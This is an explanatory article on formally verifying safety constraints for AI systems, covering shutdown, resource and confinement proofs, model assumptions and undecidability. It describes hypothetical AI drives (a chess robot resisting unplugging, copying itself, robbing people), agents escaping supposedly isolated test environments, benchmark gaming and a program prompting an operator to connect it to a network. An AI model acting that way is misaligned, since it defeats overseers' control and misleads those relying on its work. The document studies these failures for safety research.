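# Proving safety constraints on autonomous AI from formal models of its hardware and programming environment

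## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or device behaves as its builders require. Engineers have used it on processors, cryptographic protocols, compilers and operating systems. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, proposed using it on autonomous systems, meaning machines that choose actions without a person approving each one. Before switching on such a machine, its builders would set limits on it and prove that its program stays within them.

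He presented the idea in a 2011 conference talk, *Design Principles for a Safe and Beneficial AGI Infrastructure* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the range of abilities that people have). He developed it in a 2014 paper, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, which he had posted as a preprint a year earlier. In his proposal, builders first write a formal model of the hardware and of the programming environment, which is the language, compiler, libraries and operating system through which a program runs. A formal model is a mathematical description of a system, exact enough to prove theorems about the system's behaviour. Within that model, the builders then prove that the program obeys certain safety constraints, which are precisely stated limits on its behaviour.

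In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, Omohundro (2013) expected the method to reach systems that operate freely in the world only "over the longer term". At first, builders would have to severely restrict the operating environment, which is everything outside the program that can affect it or that it can affect, including inputs, devices, networks and people. The restricted systems would then help to design freer successors. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) compared this to using a wooden form to hold up a stone arch until the arch can stand. A decade later, in *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) widened the aim to any requirements that people specify, and called this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI.

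### Four constraints and the reason for them

In 2013 Omohundro gave four examples of constraints that builders should be able to prove of early systems:

- The system runs only on specified hardware.
- It uses only specified resources.
- It shuts down reliably in specified conditions.
- It limits its own self-improvement so that the constraints stay in force.

The four statements in the list concern which processor runs the program, how much memory and time it takes, whether it halts and how its code may change. A mathematical description of a computer can contain all of that, so they can be proved early. But none of them covers harm, honesty or people, so together they amount to much less than safety in the everyday sense. A program could satisfy all four and still print instructions for making a poison.

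The limit on self-improvement protects the other properties on the list. A proof applies only to the program it was written for, so if that program rewrites itself, the guarantees about hardware, resources and shutdown lapse unless every permitted rewrite preserves them. Omohundro's 2011 slides add a property with a similar purpose, that any computation the program starts must also obey the limits. Without it, a program could stay on its own machine, as the proof requires, and launch a copy without those limits somewhere else.

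The choice of constraints rests on an argument that Omohundro had been making for years. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, or drives, "unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example, which he used again in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot ranks its possible actions by how many wins it expects from each. It would win no more games if someone unplugged it, so actions that prevent unplugging rank high. Acquiring more processors also ranks high because they allow a deeper search, as does making copies of itself that play further games. The robot also has reason to rewrite its own code, since better algorithms would help it win for as long as it runs. None of these actions was written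 into its goal, but the robot has no reason to avoid them, even if they involve theft or injury, because its score counts only chess wins.

The 2011 slides present parts of the argument as theorems, which state that under listed assumptions, rational systems resist shutdown, seek more resources and keep their goals. One assumption is that the mind lies outside its environment. No actual robot meets this assumption exactly, because a robot's processor is part of the environment it acts in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the existing arguments "primarily philosophical" and built formal models to support them.

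Full rationality also takes more computation than any real system can manage. With *S* possible sensations, *A* possible actions and *N* steps to plan for, the straightforward way of finding the best action takes on the order of *N* × *S*<sup>*N*</sup> × *A*<sup>*N*</sup> operations, which is 10<sup>21</sup> when all three numbers are ten. Omohundro accepted this but argued that systems that only approximate rationality show the same drives once they are powerful enough.

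The four constraints would have some use even if Omohundro were wrong about the drives. A cap on memory also contains a program that overruns its share through an ordinary bug, though the quotas that operating systems already enforce are usually good enough for that. The main reason to seek a proof is the expectation, based on the drives, that a capable system will search for the one case in which the quota fails. Omohundro had once been more pessimistic about barriers of any sort. In a 2008 talk, which he published as a transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that an intelligent system would treat them as problems to solve, and he called the attempt to stop self-improvement "a hopeless task". The later proposal is less of a reversal than it sounds, because in 2008 he was discussing unproven operating-system barriers, and by 2011 he wanted to confine self-improvement to specified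 types rather than prevent it.

### What a proof covers

As a toy example of such a proof, suppose a program may use at most 200 units of memory. It keeps a count *u* of the units in use, starting from 0. When a request for *n* more units arrives, the program grants it only if *u* + *n* ≤ 200, and then adds *n* to *u*. When it releases units, it subtracts them from *u*, and it never releases more than it holds. A specification is the full formal statement of what a program must do or must never do. The specification here is that *u* never exceeds 200.

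The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ *u* ≤ 200, which holds at the start because *u* is 0. Suppose it holds before some step. If the step is a request, the program either refuses it, leaving *u* unchanged, or grants it after checking that the new total is at most 200. If the step is a release, *u* falls, but never below 0. The program has no other steps, so the invariant holds after every possible sequence of requests and releases.

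A test runs the program on some inputs and checks the outputs. Passing ten thousand sequences of requests does not guarantee that the program will handle the next one correctly. *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (Omohundro, 2015) reports that Intel had to write off $475 million over a flaw in the Pentium processor's division circuit, and afterwards began to verify its hardware formally. There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of 64-bit numbers to divide, and checking a billion pairs every second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. A proof can cover all the pairs at once because it is derived from how the circuit works, without running it.

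Proofs about real software are long, and people make mistakes in long proofs. Engineers therefore write them in a formal language and run them through a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if each step follows the rules of logic. The checker rejects a bad step whether the proof came from a person or an untrusted AI system. Omohundro pointed out that proof checkers are short, easy to write and simple enough for people to check directly, which gives a foundation for trusting far more complicated proofs. In a comment on the post *Provably Safe AI*, he added that even the most powerful AGI cannot prove a falsehood. This is true of logic, but a checker with a bug might still accept a false proof, which is why it matters that checkers are short.

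The checker is part of the trusted base, which is everything that nobody has proved but that must be right for the theorem to hold of the real system. If the proof about memory covered only the program's source code, the trusted base also includes the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of UNIX, described in his Turing Award lecture how to alter a compiler so that it inserts a back door into UNIX and makes the same change to new copies of itself, with no trace in any source code. Omohundro concluded that builders need formal methods at every level of a system. Even then, the specification may not capture what the builders intended. If the program can store data on a disk that *u* does not count, it can exceed the limit they had in mind while the theorem about *u* remains true.

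### A theorem about the model

The proof about memory treated *u* as an ordinary whole number. If the processor keeps *u* in an 8-bit register, however, *u* can only range from 0 to 255, and a sum above 255 wraps around to start again from 0. Suppose the program has 150 units in use and receives a request for 150 more. The sum should be 300, but the register stores 300 − 256 = 44. Because 44 is below the limit of 200, the program grants the request and now has 300 units in use. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumed that *u* could be any whole number, and the register can hold only 256 of them.

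A mismatch of this kind caused the Ariane 5 rocket to explode shortly after takeoff in June 1996, at a cost of $500 million. Omohundro recounts that an overflow occurred when the rocket's software tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point value into a 16-bit integer.

The rest of the subject turns on this point. A theorem is about the model, and it reaches the real machine only as far as the model is accurate. One can write the dependence down. If the theorem excludes every violation inside the model, then a violation on the real machine can happen only if the machine departs from the model at some moment, and therefore

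P(violation) ≤ P(the machine departs from the model during the run).

The proof removes the risk that comes from the program's own logic. It does not establish the size of the right-hand side, so the builders need measurement and engineering for that.

The builders can also improve the model by adding 8-bit registers to it. The proof about the memory program then fails at the request step, which reveals the bug before anything runs. (The fix is to check whether *n* ≤ 200 − *u*, since every quantity in that comparison stays within the register's range.) The improved model still has omissions, such as the possibility that a cosmic ray flips a stored bit.

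All this counts against a claim Omohundro made in 2015. He argued that there should be a very convincing argument for an advanced system's safety before anyone deploys it, and that such an argument, if rigorously correct, is a mathematical proof. But an argument about a physical machine also needs the premise that the machine matches the model, and that premise requires evidence. Omohundro had more or less granted this in the abstract of his 2012 *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, where he observed that proofs are only as good as the models and gave this as the reason for keeping early systems in "very restricted and controlled environments". In such environments fewer things can affect the program, so the model needs to represent fewer things correctly. In his 2011 slides he complained that chip makers had not designed their products for accurate formal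 modelling, but in 2013 he judged hardware technology probably good enough for purely computational systems that follow a formal model reliably.

### Proved constraints and built-in preferences

A builder who wants a machine to stay on one computer can go about it in two ways. One is an external constraint, a limit that the builders prove about the system using their own model of it. The other is a built-in preference, which forms part of the system's goal. In the vocabulary of economics that Omohundro used, it is a term in the utility function, the formula by which the system scores outcomes. (These are his labels of 2013. The 2011 slides call the proved limits "internal constraints" and keep "external" for social contracts, monitoring and policing.)

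Omohundro wrote that builders can in principle impose an external constraint on any system, whatever its utility function. He wanted the preference as well, because a system whose goal conflicts with the constraint has an incentive to seek out states in which the model is wrong. Such a system works to raise the right-hand side of the inequality above.

Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012) uses an example to show why shaping a robot's preferences is not enough to constrain it. A chess robot has started robbing people at cash machines to pay for chess books. Its designer gives a low score to any outcome in which the robot is within ten feet of a cash machine. Money would still help the robot play more chess, so it robs people from just over ten feet away. If the designer penalises stealing, the robot looks for a way to get money that does not count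 as stealing. If the designer penalises force, the robot hires someone else to use it.

Even a well-chosen preference can fail in ways that a proof would rule out. A system that has compliance as its goal may not be clever enough to find the actions that achieve it. The terms of its utility function also refer to things as its own model of the world represents them, so if that model differs from the builders' model, "shut down" may pick out an event that the builders would not recognise as a shutdown. A proved constraint holds relative to the builders' model, so they at least know what they have proved. In Omohundro's preferred design, the system searches for actions that serve its goal but also has preprogrammed actions that provably meet the constraints, such as switching itself off when any measured condition leaves tight bounds.

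The preference is harder to supply than the proofs. Omohundro was writing about systems whose designers write down a utility function and can add a term to it. Developers of neural networks get behaviour by training and have no such formula to edit, so they can encourage a preference but cannot install one. In *Minds Making Minds*, Omohundro (2011) listed provable constraints as the immediate task and the choice of preferences as a medium-term one.

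## Writing the safety constraints as statements that can be proved

Omohundro wrote his constraints in English. Before anyone can prove that a system shuts down reliably, someone has to define "reliably" mathematically. The definition determines which kind of proof the builders need, and a bad definition can leave them with a valid proof of the wrong property.

A formal model has a set of states, one of which is the start state. A state is a complete record of the system at one moment, which for a computer means the contents of every memory cell and register and the current position in the program. A step relation specifies which states can follow a given state when a given input arrives from outside. Model builders usually allow any input value at any step, so a theorem proved this way holds for all inputs. A run is the sequence of states that results from one series of inputs. In *Defining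 Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treated every run as infinite by assuming that a program repeats its final state forever after it stops. They defined a property as a set of runs. A system has the property if all its runs belong to the set.

Some properties hold only if the machine's environment behaves in certain ways. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) writes the claim to prove as *E*, *M* ⊨ *P*, meaning that the machine *M* has the property *P* when its environment behaves as *E* describes. Writing out *E* makes the builders' assumptions explicit.

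### Limits that hold at every step

"Uses only specified resources" is the easiest constraint to translate. It is an invariant, like *u* ≤ 200 in the earlier memory example. Limits on processor time, disk space or network messages take the same form if the state includes a count of each.

The limit on self-improvement can also be written as an invariant requiring that, in every state, the program's current code belongs to a set of permitted programs. The hard part is defining that set, which a later section covers.

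A shutdown requirement can mean that the machine halts within *n* steps of a stop signal, for some fixed *n*, or only that it halts eventually. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) gives the standard notation for the second kind of requirement, G(*a* → F *b*), where G means "at every point in the run" and F means "then or at some later point". Here *a* would be the stop signal and *b* the halted state.

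The first version requires the machine to halt within *n* steps, so a machine that breaks it does so at an identifiable moment, when *n* steps have passed and it is still running. Alpern and Schneider call any property of this sort a safety property, and builders prove one by finding an invariant. The second version requires only that the machine eventually halt, so no finite number of steps can show that a machine has broken it, because the machine might still halt later. Alpern and Schneider call this a liveness property. To prove one, builders look for a non-negative whole number that falls at every step until the desired event happens. This number cannot fall forever, so the event must happen.

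If a machine finishes its queue of jobs before it halts, we can prove that it halts eventually, because the number of jobs left falls as it works. But if the queue can have any length, no single time limit *n* covers every queue. For a safety constraint, builders should nearly always want the bounded version, which requires the machine to halt within *n*. A machine that halts after a million years satisfies the unbounded version, and nobody watching a machine could ever observe a violation of that version, because the machine might still halt later.

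### A toy machine

A small machine is enough to show complete proofs of these properties. It works as follows:

- It has 256 memory cells, numbered 0 to 255. The program occupies cells 128 to 255, and the machine fetches instructions only from there.
- When the program asks to store a value at address *a*, the machine puts it in cell 64 + (*a* mod 64), where *a* mod 64 is the remainder after dividing *a* by 64. A store to address 200, for instance, lands in cell 72.
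- A counter *c* starts at 1,000. If *c* is a multiple of 10 at the start of a step, the machine reads the stop line, a wire from outside that is either high or low, and halts at once if the line is high. Otherwise it carries out one instruction and lowers *c* by 1. If *c* is then 0, it halts.
- A halted machine never changes again. The counter and the halt switch are not memory cells, and no instruction can alter them.

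The rules leave the program itself entirely open.

**Cells outside 64–127 never change.** The invariant is that each of these cells holds its starting value, which is true at the start. Suppose it is true before some step. Only a store can change memory, and since *a* mod 64 is between 0 and 63, the store writes to one of cells 64–127. The other cells keep their values, so the invariant is still true after the step.

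Because the program sits in cells 128 to 255, this also proves that it never rewrites its own text. Its behaviour can still change, though, because it can treat the numbers in cells 64 to 127 as commands in a little language of its own.

**The machine halts within 1,000 steps.** The invariant is that after *t* steps, either the machine has halted or *c* = 1,000 − *t* with *c* greater than 0. This holds at the start, when *t* is 0 and *c* is 1,000. Suppose it holds after *t* steps and the machine is still running. The next step either halts the machine or lowers *c* to 1,000 − (*t* + 1). If *c* reaches 0, the machine halts, so the invariant still holds after *t* + 1 steps. A machine still running after 1,000 steps would need *c* to be both equal to 0 and greater than 0, which is impossible.

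**The machine halts within 10 steps of the stop line going high and staying high.** Let *d* be *c* mod 10 when the line goes high. If *d* is 0, the machine reads the line in the next step and halts. If *d* is greater than 0, the next step carries out an instruction and lowers *d* by 1. By induction on *d*, the machine halts in step *d* + 1 at the latest, and *d* is at most 9. (If *c* was already below 10, the counter runs out after *c* steps, which is sooner still.)

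The words "and staying high" are an assumption about the environment. If the line goes high when *c* is 999 and drops again before *c* reaches 990, the machine misses the signal and may run for another 990 steps. Whether the line stays high depends on the button, the wire and the person pressing the button, not on the machine's rules. Ten steps are enough for the proof, but the theorem does not cover a button that springs back sooner.

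*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) recommends that designers identify such assumptions and have the system monitor them while it operates. The toy machine cannot monitor this one, because it reads the line only every tenth step. Its builders could add a latch, a circuit that keeps the line high once someone has raised it, and include the latch in the model. They would then assume that the latch works, which is probably easier to check than how long people hold down buttons.

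### Leaks and pairs of runs

Keeping a program on one machine requires something like a ban on leaking information, since anyone who obtains the code can run it elsewhere. Omohundro's four constraints don't include such a ban. Suppose cell 5 of the toy machine holds a password and the operators read cells 64 to 127 after the machine halts. The program can load the password and store it in cell 64 without violating any of the three theorems, because they restrict where it writes but not what it reads.

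No single output reveals whether this has happened. If the password is 17 and the operators find 17 in cell 64, the program may have copied the password, or it may write 17 there every time. To tell the difference, they have to compare runs with different passwords. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use the name hyperproperty for requirements on whole sets of runs. Finkbeiner writes one of them, observational determinism, as

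∀π. ∀π′. (*l*<sub>π</sub> ↔ *l*<sub>π′</sub>) → G(*o*<sub>π</sub> ↔ *o*<sub>π′</sub>).

Here π and π′ are any two runs, *l* is the public input and *o* is the public output. If two runs have the same public input, their public outputs must agree at every step, whatever the secrets are.

The toy machine satisfies this if it redirects loads in the same way as stores, so that the program can read data only from cells 64 to 127. Take two runs that initially differ only in cells 0 to 63 and receive the same signals on the stop line. The invariant is now that the two runs agree on everything except those cells. In each step both runs fetch the same instruction, load and store the same values, and change the counter in the same way, so they still agree afterwards. The password therefore affects neither the output nor the step at which the machine halts. Clarkson and Schneider showed that invariants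 can prove the whole class of hyperproperties whose violations show up in a fixed number of runs.

Builders can sometimes use a cruder rule that applies to each run separately. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a rule that forbids the system from writing to the network after it reads a file. Proving that a system follows such a rule is simpler, but the rule blocks harmless messages too.

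Some information-flow policies can hold for a specification but fail for a system that correctly implements it, which cannot happen with invariants on single runs. For example, a specification might allow a system to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the specification satisfies the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. But an implementation that always outputs the secret bit also meets the specification, and it violates the policy. Observational determinism avoids this problem because removing runs from a system only leaves fewer pairs of runs to compare.

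In all these definitions, an observer sees only what the model defines as output. Omohundro cites an attack in which one virtual machine extracted a decryption key from another on the same computer using traces left in the processor's instruction cache. A proof whose *o* leaves out the cache does not cover that attack.

### Why software cannot identify its own machine

The constraint "runs only on specified hardware" is hard to express this way because the toy machine's states describe only the toy machine. If someone copies its 256 cells to a laptop and simulates the rest of the machine with a counter that starts at a million, the theorem about 1,000 steps remains true of the original but does not apply to the copy.

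Having the program check where it is running, and stop if it is on the wrong machine, does not solve the problem, because a simulator can supply the values that pass the check. Suppose the simulated machine starts in the same state as the real one, and the simulator answers every request for a serial number or the time as the real machine would. If the two machines match before a step, they also match after it. By induction they match throughout, so any test the program makes gives the same result on both. The existence of such simulators is a basic fact of computing. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) defines a universal Turing machine as one that produces the same result as any machine whose description it receives.

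The argument fails if the real hardware contains something the simulator's owner cannot copy, such as a secret key sealed inside the processor. The model then has to include the key, and the key's secrecy is a physical assumption, which the section on processors examines.

### What undecidability rules out

Critics also object more generally that mathematics forbids verification of this kind. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Computer scientists therefore call this problem, the halting problem, undecidable. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The theorem does not apply to properties of the program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static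 and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out that a procedure can easily decide whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.

Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to show that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will harm people. Suppose such a procedure existed. Take any program *T*, isolated from the world so that it can do no harm itself, and write a new program that first runs *T* and then carries out some harmful action. The new program harms people exactly when *T* halts, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The same argument works with "writes to cell 5" in place of "harms people".

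These results concern procedures that must give the right answer for every program. Builders who want to constrain their own system need a proof about only that system's program, which they can design to keep the proof short. Alfonseca and colleagues note that the halting problem does not make every program unpredictable. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI systems are uncontainable, says that the Alfonseca result holds "only for arbitrary programs".

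The toy machine's counter makes it easy to prove that the machine halts. The proof doesn't depend on the program, so it covers every program that fits into cells 128 to 255, including one written to defeat a verifier. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) likewise propose building AI systems that always halt and assembling them from proved parts, using operations that preserve the proved property. In their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, they suggest a global counter of execution steps as one way to force halting.

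"Resolve" in the 2025 title is too strong, because a question can be decidable and still be impossible in practice to settle by search. Any computer with finite memory has finitely many states, so a procedure could in principle examine them all. But if each cell of the toy machine holds eight bits, its memory alone has 2<sup>2048</sup> possible contents, roughly 3 × 10<sup>616</sup>. The inductive proofs above took only a paragraph each because they used the machine's structure instead of checking every state.

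Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for a single fixed, finite system, but argues that no verifier can be sound (it never approves an unsafe system), complete (it approves every safe one) and tractable (it finishes in a practical amount of time) all at once. Builders who insist on a proof give up completeness, because they reject any program without one, including some that are safe. They lose some useful programs this way, but the programs they approve are no less safe. He also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system will stay safe after it modifies itself, but the theorem assumes that the method of modification turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. It therefore does not apply to builders who allow only rewrites that provably preserve the constraint.

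Alfonseca and colleagues' better objection concerns usefulness. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligent machine would take in the state of the world and help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. A machine with 64 writable cells and 1,000 steps could not solve such problems. Omohundro's plan needs systems that are restricted enough for proof but still capable enough to help design their successors. Whether such systems exist is an engineering question that Turing's and Rice's theorems do not settle.

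### Proving the wrong statement

Suppose the toy machine's builder had written the shutdown constraint as "the machine never halts more than 10 steps after the stop line goes high." A machine with no counter that ignores the stop line and runs forever would satisfy this constraint, because it never halts and so never halts late. A proof checker would be right to accept a proof of this.

The mistake is similar to proving only that a program is partially correct, meaning that it never finishes with a wrong result. A program that never finishes also meets that standard. Alpern and Schneider describe total correctness as partial correctness together with termination. The corrected shutdown constraint must likewise require the halt: if the line has been high for 10 steps in a row, the machine is in the halted state by the end of the tenth step.

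A theorem is also useless if its assumption never holds. Suppose a builder assumes that the line stays high for 500 steps, then installs a button that releases it after 50. The theorem is true but never applies. Published definitions also have gaps that a user may not expect. Clarkson and Schneider note that one well-known version of observational determinism treats two runs as equivalent if they differ only in that one stops earlier, so a program may reveal a secret by whether it stops.

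No one can prove that a formula matches the English constraint it came from, because a proof would need both to be stated precisely. Alpern and Schneider wrote that it "seems naive to hope for a proof" that their own definitions are correct, since "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts. According to Wing, people who verify a system have to assume that *E* and *P* are right, and may find during the work that they must change one of them.

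Some requirements are much harder to write down than others. Seshia and colleagues ask how designers would specify the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects, and they doubt that designers need to. They would rather specify the behaviour of the whole car, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving.

Even so, somebody has to check that each formula means what it was supposed to mean. An easy way is to test whether obviously unsafe machines satisfy it. This test would have shown the fault in the shutdown constraint, because a machine with no off switch could satisfy it.

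## Choosing an operating environment that can be modelled completely

The toy machine's shutdown theorem assumed that the stop line stays high once someone raises it. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) write φ for such assumptions about the environment and ψ for the behaviour that a theorem guarantees when they hold. Careful specification deals with mistakes in ψ, and builders restrict the operating environment to make φ true.

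Russell and colleagues point out that ordinary software has an advantage here because its correctness is relative to a fixed and known machine model. The author of a sorting program has to be right only about the instructions the processor carries out, whereas a robot's behaviour depends on all of its surroundings, which its designer knows only in part.

### Why open environments resist proof

Builders can prove a constraint without knowing what an environment will do if their model allows everything the real environment can do, and more, and the proof covers all of it. According to Seshia and colleagues, this usually works for device drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as disks, because the interface between driver and disk is well defined. The model can let the disk return any data, or an error, at any moment, so a driver that is safe in the model is also safe with the real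 disk.

Suppose we apply the same method to a car in city traffic. The car needs 25 metres to stop, and the constraint is that it never hits a pedestrian. If the model lets pedestrians appear anywhere at any time, one can appear 10 metres ahead, and no control program can avoid the collision, so the proof fails for every program. Seshia and colleagues expect models of this kind to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. The builders can make the theorem provable by assuming that nobody steps out within 25 metres, but φ is then a claim about pedestrians that will sometimes be false.

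The case for starting with restricted environments is mostly about φ. With a disk, the builders can allow for everything that might happen and still have a provable theorem. In traffic, each possibility they allow for makes φ more credible but the proof harder, and the theorem stops being provable long before φ is safe to believe. Seshia and colleagues add that it may be impossible even to list all the features of a street that a model should contain.

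Russell and colleagues suggest a way round this: proving that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. For example, one might prove that the car brakes whenever its sensors report a pedestrian within stopping distance. Such a proof is useful and does not require a model of the street. But it is much weaker than a proof that the car hits nobody, because it does not cover a pedestrian whom the camera misses.

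### What makes an environment modelable

Suppose a machine has one input wire, which carries one byte at a time. The byte 0 means "stop", 1 means "run the next job" and 2 means "print a report". The builders could assume that only these three bytes ever arrive, but that is an assumption about whoever is at the other end of the wire. They do better to add a rule that the machine halts on any of the other 253 values. The proof then has a case for every byte, and the assumption about the sender disappears from φ. (Silence needs a case as well, since a byte may fail to arrive.)

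A known format makes complete modelling possible because it separates the inputs that the machine recognises from all the rest, which a single rule can handle. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes a way to build simulated environments that uses a similar rule. Each simulation has a declared state and a discrete set of actions, and illegal actions do nothing, so the next state is always defined. The method does not extend to environments made of raw pixels. Doing nothing is harmless in a simulation but can be dangerous in a machine, which would keep running if it ignored a garbled stop command. Halting is the safer default, although it lets anyone with access to the wire shut the machine down by sending noise.

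The builders also need to keep the number of channels small and know that they have found them all. Ten one-byte channels have about 10<sup>24</sup> possible combinations of inputs. A proof need not check each combination separately, but it must account for every way a message on one channel can change how a message on another is handled. Missing a channel is worse, because the theorem then does not cover that channel at all. In Omohundro's example, a decryption key was stolen through a processor cache that nobody had intended as an output.

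Finally, the constraint should not depend on physical effects that the model would have to predict. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) argues that in an open, changing world nobody can certify that a model is complete, because reasoning inside the model cannot reveal what the model omits. It makes an exception for bounded cases such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If the circuit only has to output (*x* + *y*) mod 256, a model containing all 65,536 pairs of inputs omits nothing relevant. If its timing or temperature also matters, the model has to cover more and may again omit something relevant. A model is therefore complete only with respect to a given constraint.

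### A program that reads a file and prints an answer

For a program of this kind, the theorem has to assume that:

- the file is a sequence of bytes below some maximum length, and does not change while the program reads it;
- the operating system delivers those bytes or reports an error;
- no other program alters this one's memory;
- the processor carries out each instruction as its model describes.

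None of these assumptions is about people or the contents of the file. A later section follows a proof about a program that counts the words in a file, from the program's specification down to the processor.

Verification at this level already works on software that people use. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) describes OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic, an AI developer, and Theorem, which supplied the formal models of the processor and Linux. The project starts from fuzz harnesses, small test programs that feed bytes to a library (a collection of routines for other programs to call). An AI agent writes a proof for each harness that it ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no memory errors or failed checks, whatever the modelled operating system returns. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The project covered 239 harnesses in 123 libraries and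 found hundreds of bugs, some of which only an input of tens of megabytes would trigger.

Even in this setting, builders can easily choose an environment that is too small. A library's environment includes the program that calls it, but a fuzz harness usually makes one fixed series of calls. Lim and colleagues give the example of an invented library that reads a stream of data in pieces. Its harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, and one can prove that this never crashes. But the library limits each request to the stream's total length instead of the number of bytes remaining. If a program asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second request starts at byte 40, where only 24 bytes are left. The library allows the request because 40 is less than 64, and reads 16 bytes past the end.

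Lim and colleagues worry that a "verified" label on such a library would give false assurance. They propose harnesses that can turn their input into any legal series of calls, so that a proof covers every program that uses the library correctly. These proofs are harder because a series of calls can be any length and the library's state persists from one call to the next. They have published harnesses for 29 libraries as open problems.

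### An agent with network access

Builders can treat whatever comes back from a network as arbitrary bytes, just as they treat a file. They can therefore still prove that an agent never uses more than 200 units of its own memory. But the agent could rent a server and do its work there while its own count stays below 200, much as the earlier memory program could spill onto a disk that nobody counted. To prove the limit in the sense they intended, they would have to assume:

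- what each remote service does on receiving any message that the agent can send;
- that the service goes on behaving this way after its owner updates it;
- that each address leads to the service the builders had in mind;
- what other users of the service do in the meantime.

Other users can undo even a cautious agent's precautions. An agent might check that nobody is using a file, but somebody could open it before the agent deletes it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agent security, identifies command shells, distributed databases and cloud services as having unbounded state spaces, which rules out checking every state. Shells are especially hard to model because a message to a shell can itself be a program. No general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, so the builders would have to limit the agent to commands they can analyse.

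They could instead block the network, or allow access to a single address. The theorem about the agent then holds only if the block works, which needs its own proof or at least evidence. According to OpenAI and to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), AI agents under test in 2026 reached other organisations' real systems from environments that their developers had believed were closed off. Neither company claims to have formally proved that the environments were isolated.

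### A robot among people

Suppose the constraint is that a robot never runs into anyone. Its builders must assume that the sensors detect every person within some distance, that people move no faster than some speed, that the brakes and the floor together slow the robot at some minimum rate, and that each part responds to commands in time. These assumptions about physics and people are true most of the time, which is why Omohundro wrote that builders can constrain purely digital systems precisely but physical systems only probabilistically.

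*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) gives a similar list of obstacles, including open-world conditions, imperfect perception and unpredictable human behaviour. Human behaviour is perhaps the worst obstacle. Researchers have modelled people as able to do anything within set limits, as random processes, or with models learned from data. Seshia and colleagues warn that the quality of a learned model depends on its data, and that the whole proof must account for the model's uncertainty.

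In *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Require Progress Across all of Computer Science*, Hager, Bryant and colleagues (2017) contrast the success of verification on purely digital computation with the difficulty of household robots and automated vehicles. Nobody can anticipate every situation a vehicle might meet, they write, but builders may still be able to verify specific bounds on what it does. For example, builders might prove that the control program never commands a speed above one metre per second. This proof concerns only the program's output, so it is no harder than a proof about the program that reads a file. Whether the robot keeps to that speed on a slope depends on physical motion, which a later section covers.

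### Useful work for a confined system

If the file-reading program is the only one whose environment builders can model well, then Omohundro's early systems have to be useful in that kind of environment. Alfonseca and colleagues doubted that anything so restricted could be of much use. The best counterexamples are problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

Finding proofs is the clearest case. The input file holds a formal statement, the system prints a candidate proof, and a proof checker accepts or rejects it. Krentsel and colleagues say that when a proof is checked in a specified formal system, the gap between model and world can effectively disappear, because the rules of the formal system are the only world that matters. This work can be both large and practical. The proofs in OSS-Verify typically run to about 600,000 lines, and Lim and colleagues think that people hardly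 need to review them if they trust the checker, the theorem statements and the models. An AI system could find such proofs without a network, since it needs only the code, the models and the checker's output. Omohundro's plan also requires this work, because each freer successor needs new proofs.

Writing programs is more difficult, because a checker can judge a program only against a specification. When the agent in OSS-Verify finds a genuine bug, it patches the library and proves that the patched version never crashes. It could meet that requirement by rewriting the library to do almost nothing, so the project penalises patches and audits a log of them. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI system that took a similar shortcut when asked to speed up a program that stores values and returns them on request. The benchmark used predictable values, so the new program regenerated them instead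 of storing them. It ran about six times as fast and passed every correctness test. A proof would also have missed the problem if the specification did not include keeping the customer's data.

Speeding up an existing program can be easier to specify, since the builders can require the new version to behave exactly like the old one on every input, though this also preserves the old version's bugs.

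### People who read the answer

The model of a confined system ends at its output, but people read that output and act on it. They may believe a wrong answer because it is persuasive, or cause harm by using a correct one. Krentsel and colleagues observe that deploying a program may change how users behave, and no model of the file and the processor includes users. A reader can even remove the restrictions. If the program prints that it could finish the job with a network connection, and an operator plugs in a cable, the program has broken no constraint, but φ is now false and the theorem no longer applies.

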